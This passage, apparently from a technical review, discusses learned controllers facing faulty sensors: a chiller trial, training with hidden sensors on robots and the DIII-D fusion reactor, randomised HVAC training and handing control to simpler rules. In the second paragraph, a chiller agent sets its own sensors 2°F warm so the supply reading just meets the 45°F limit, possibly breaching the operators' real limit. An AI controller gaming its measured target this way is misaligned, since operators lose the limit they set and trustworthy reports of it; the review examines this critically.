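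Luo and colleagues found sensor problems in both the historical and the live data, including missing readings, impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units. They recalculated some of the faulty values from other measurements and dropped the rest from training. During live control, the system filled short gaps with a recent value. Automatic checks caught many faults, but the team found others only by watching the agent closely or after the fallback had taken over.

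The sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The agent learned to save energy by setting the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as the agent correcting for poor calibration, which is right if the main sensor was accurate. But if that sensor read 2°F low, the water was actually at 47°F, above the limit its operators cared about. All ten networks learn from the same readings, so they could agree closely whether or not the main sensor was accurate.

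The trials are good evidence that a learned controller can save energy with these safeguards in place, but the team had too little time to test the safeguards separately, so there is much less evidence of how well each one works.

### Training with broken sensors

A designer can also break sensors on purpose during training, so that the policy learns to manage without them. *Admissable* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) replaces each missing reading with zero and adds an input that is 1 when the reading is missing and 0 otherwise. Without that flag, a policy could not distinguish a real zero from a missing reading.

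They trained simulated walking robots with one sensor missing in each run. One group of robots lost a sensor at random. For the other group, the program hid each sensor with probability proportional to

1 ÷ (return without that sensor − lowest possible return)

If a robot's return is 1,000 without one sensor and 250 without another, and the lowest possible return is zero, the program hides the second sensor four times as often. The researchers then scored each robot by its return when it lost the sensor it needed most. Targeted training did better than random training on all three types of robot, especially those with more sensors. On the type with 105 readings, the randomly trained robot failed catastrophically when it lost that sensor.

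An average would hide such a weakness. If a robot with 105 sensors scores zero when one particular sensor is missing and 3,000 when any other is missing, its average is still 2,971. An engineer should therefore look at the robot's score without each sensor separately. The method has so far covered only one missing sensor at a time, and only in simulation.

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control the shape of the hot plasma in DIII-D, an experimental fusion reactor, using 114 magnetic sensors that may fail. They hid each sensor with a fixed probability in every training run, then tested the agents in simulation without the 33 sensors that were out of use on the real machine.

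| Training | Average shape error |
|---|---|
| 10% of sensors hidden | 5.4 cm |
| 30% hidden | 4.1 cm |
| 50% hidden | 3.9 cm, but sometimes lost the required type of plasma shape |
| Exactly the 33 broken sensors hidden | 3.4 cm |

Hiding 30% gave the best compromise, and its error came within 0.7 cm of that of an agent trained for that exact fault. However, the paper also reports an error of 4.0 cm on the same broken sensors for an agent it describes as trained without random hiding. With one training run per setting, it is hard to say how much the hiding helped.

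The agent then controlled the real reactor in two experiments. In one of them, an important point on the plasma's edge was 6.9 cm from its target, compared with 2.8 cm in an independent simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the reactor's raw magnetic readings may have a constant offset. If so, the agent, which had trained with missing readings, was receiving wrong ones. In the independent simulator, the reactor's existing controller, which engineers had tuned for these conditions, was more accurate than the agent.

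Varying the whole system in training has a similar drawback. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained a heating controller on simulated rooms with randomly varied insulation, heat pumps and other properties. In an unfamiliar room, its combined penalty for energy use, discomfort and strain on equipment was 51.4% lower than that of a controller trained on one room. In the room where the single-room controller had trained, its penalty was 8.7% higher than that controller's. If the single-room controller would have the same penalty in both rooms, varied training gives a lower average penalty when more than about one room in seven is unfamiliar. This estimate uses results from only one unfamiliar room, and Boitel and Zhang did not test broken sensors.

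Training robots on faults may not help them handle every fault. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trained simulated robots on random faults in their motors, bodies and surroundings. Average performance improved, but under some faults these robots did worse than robots with ordinary training. Memory may help with sensors that cut in and out. *MEMBOT* (2025) cites work in which policies with memory beat both policies without it and classical filters, but notes that few studies have focused mainly on sensor outages.

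### Handing control to a simpler rule

A simple controller can also take over while a learned one is unreliable. In *AWARE* (2023), Qiu, Mao and colleagues used this approach early in training. They found that a learning autoscaler missed its service-level objective 56 times as often as the standard Kubernetes rules during its first 100 training episodes, and took about 400 episodes to outperform them.

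In Qiu and colleagues' system, the rule-based Kubernetes autoscalers run the service at first, and the agent learns from the records. The agent takes over once its average reward reaches a threshold, set at about the autoscalers' own average reward. This cut SLO violations during training by a factor of 16.9 compared with letting the agent learn on the live service from the start. When the researchers set the threshold too high, the agent never took over, and when they set it lower, the agent took over before it was ready. The handover also depends on the reward being correct. The shop's crashed timer, for example, would raise the average reward and could put an untrained agent in charge.

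Operators can use the same fallback whenever they suspect a fault, but false alarms reduce the savings. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of healthy steps, and each alarm hands control to the simple rule for the next hour. With a step every 15 seconds and independent errors, the learned controller would run less than 1% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would run about 79% of the time, and a saving of 13% would shrink to about 10%.

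A fallback also deprives the agent of experience with faults, because the records then show only what the simple rule did.

The simple fallback rule may also depend on the broken sensor. The Kubernetes autoscalers in AWARE read measurements from the same cluster as the agent, so during a database stall they could remove servers just as the agent does. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* argues that engineers need to ask whether a measurement fault matters for a specific controller and objective, and the same question applies to a fallback. If a room's sensor sticks at 19°C and the target is 21°C, a learned controller and an ordinary thermostat will both keep heating. A schedule based on the outdoor temperature would not be affected, because it doesn't use that sensor.

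For the shop, the equivalent would be to run as many servers as before the fault, or as many as at the same hour last week. Neither choice needs load readings. Either would waste money on a quiet night and could leave too few servers for customers during a sale, so the owner would want to add some spare servers and have an engineer check the readings quickly.
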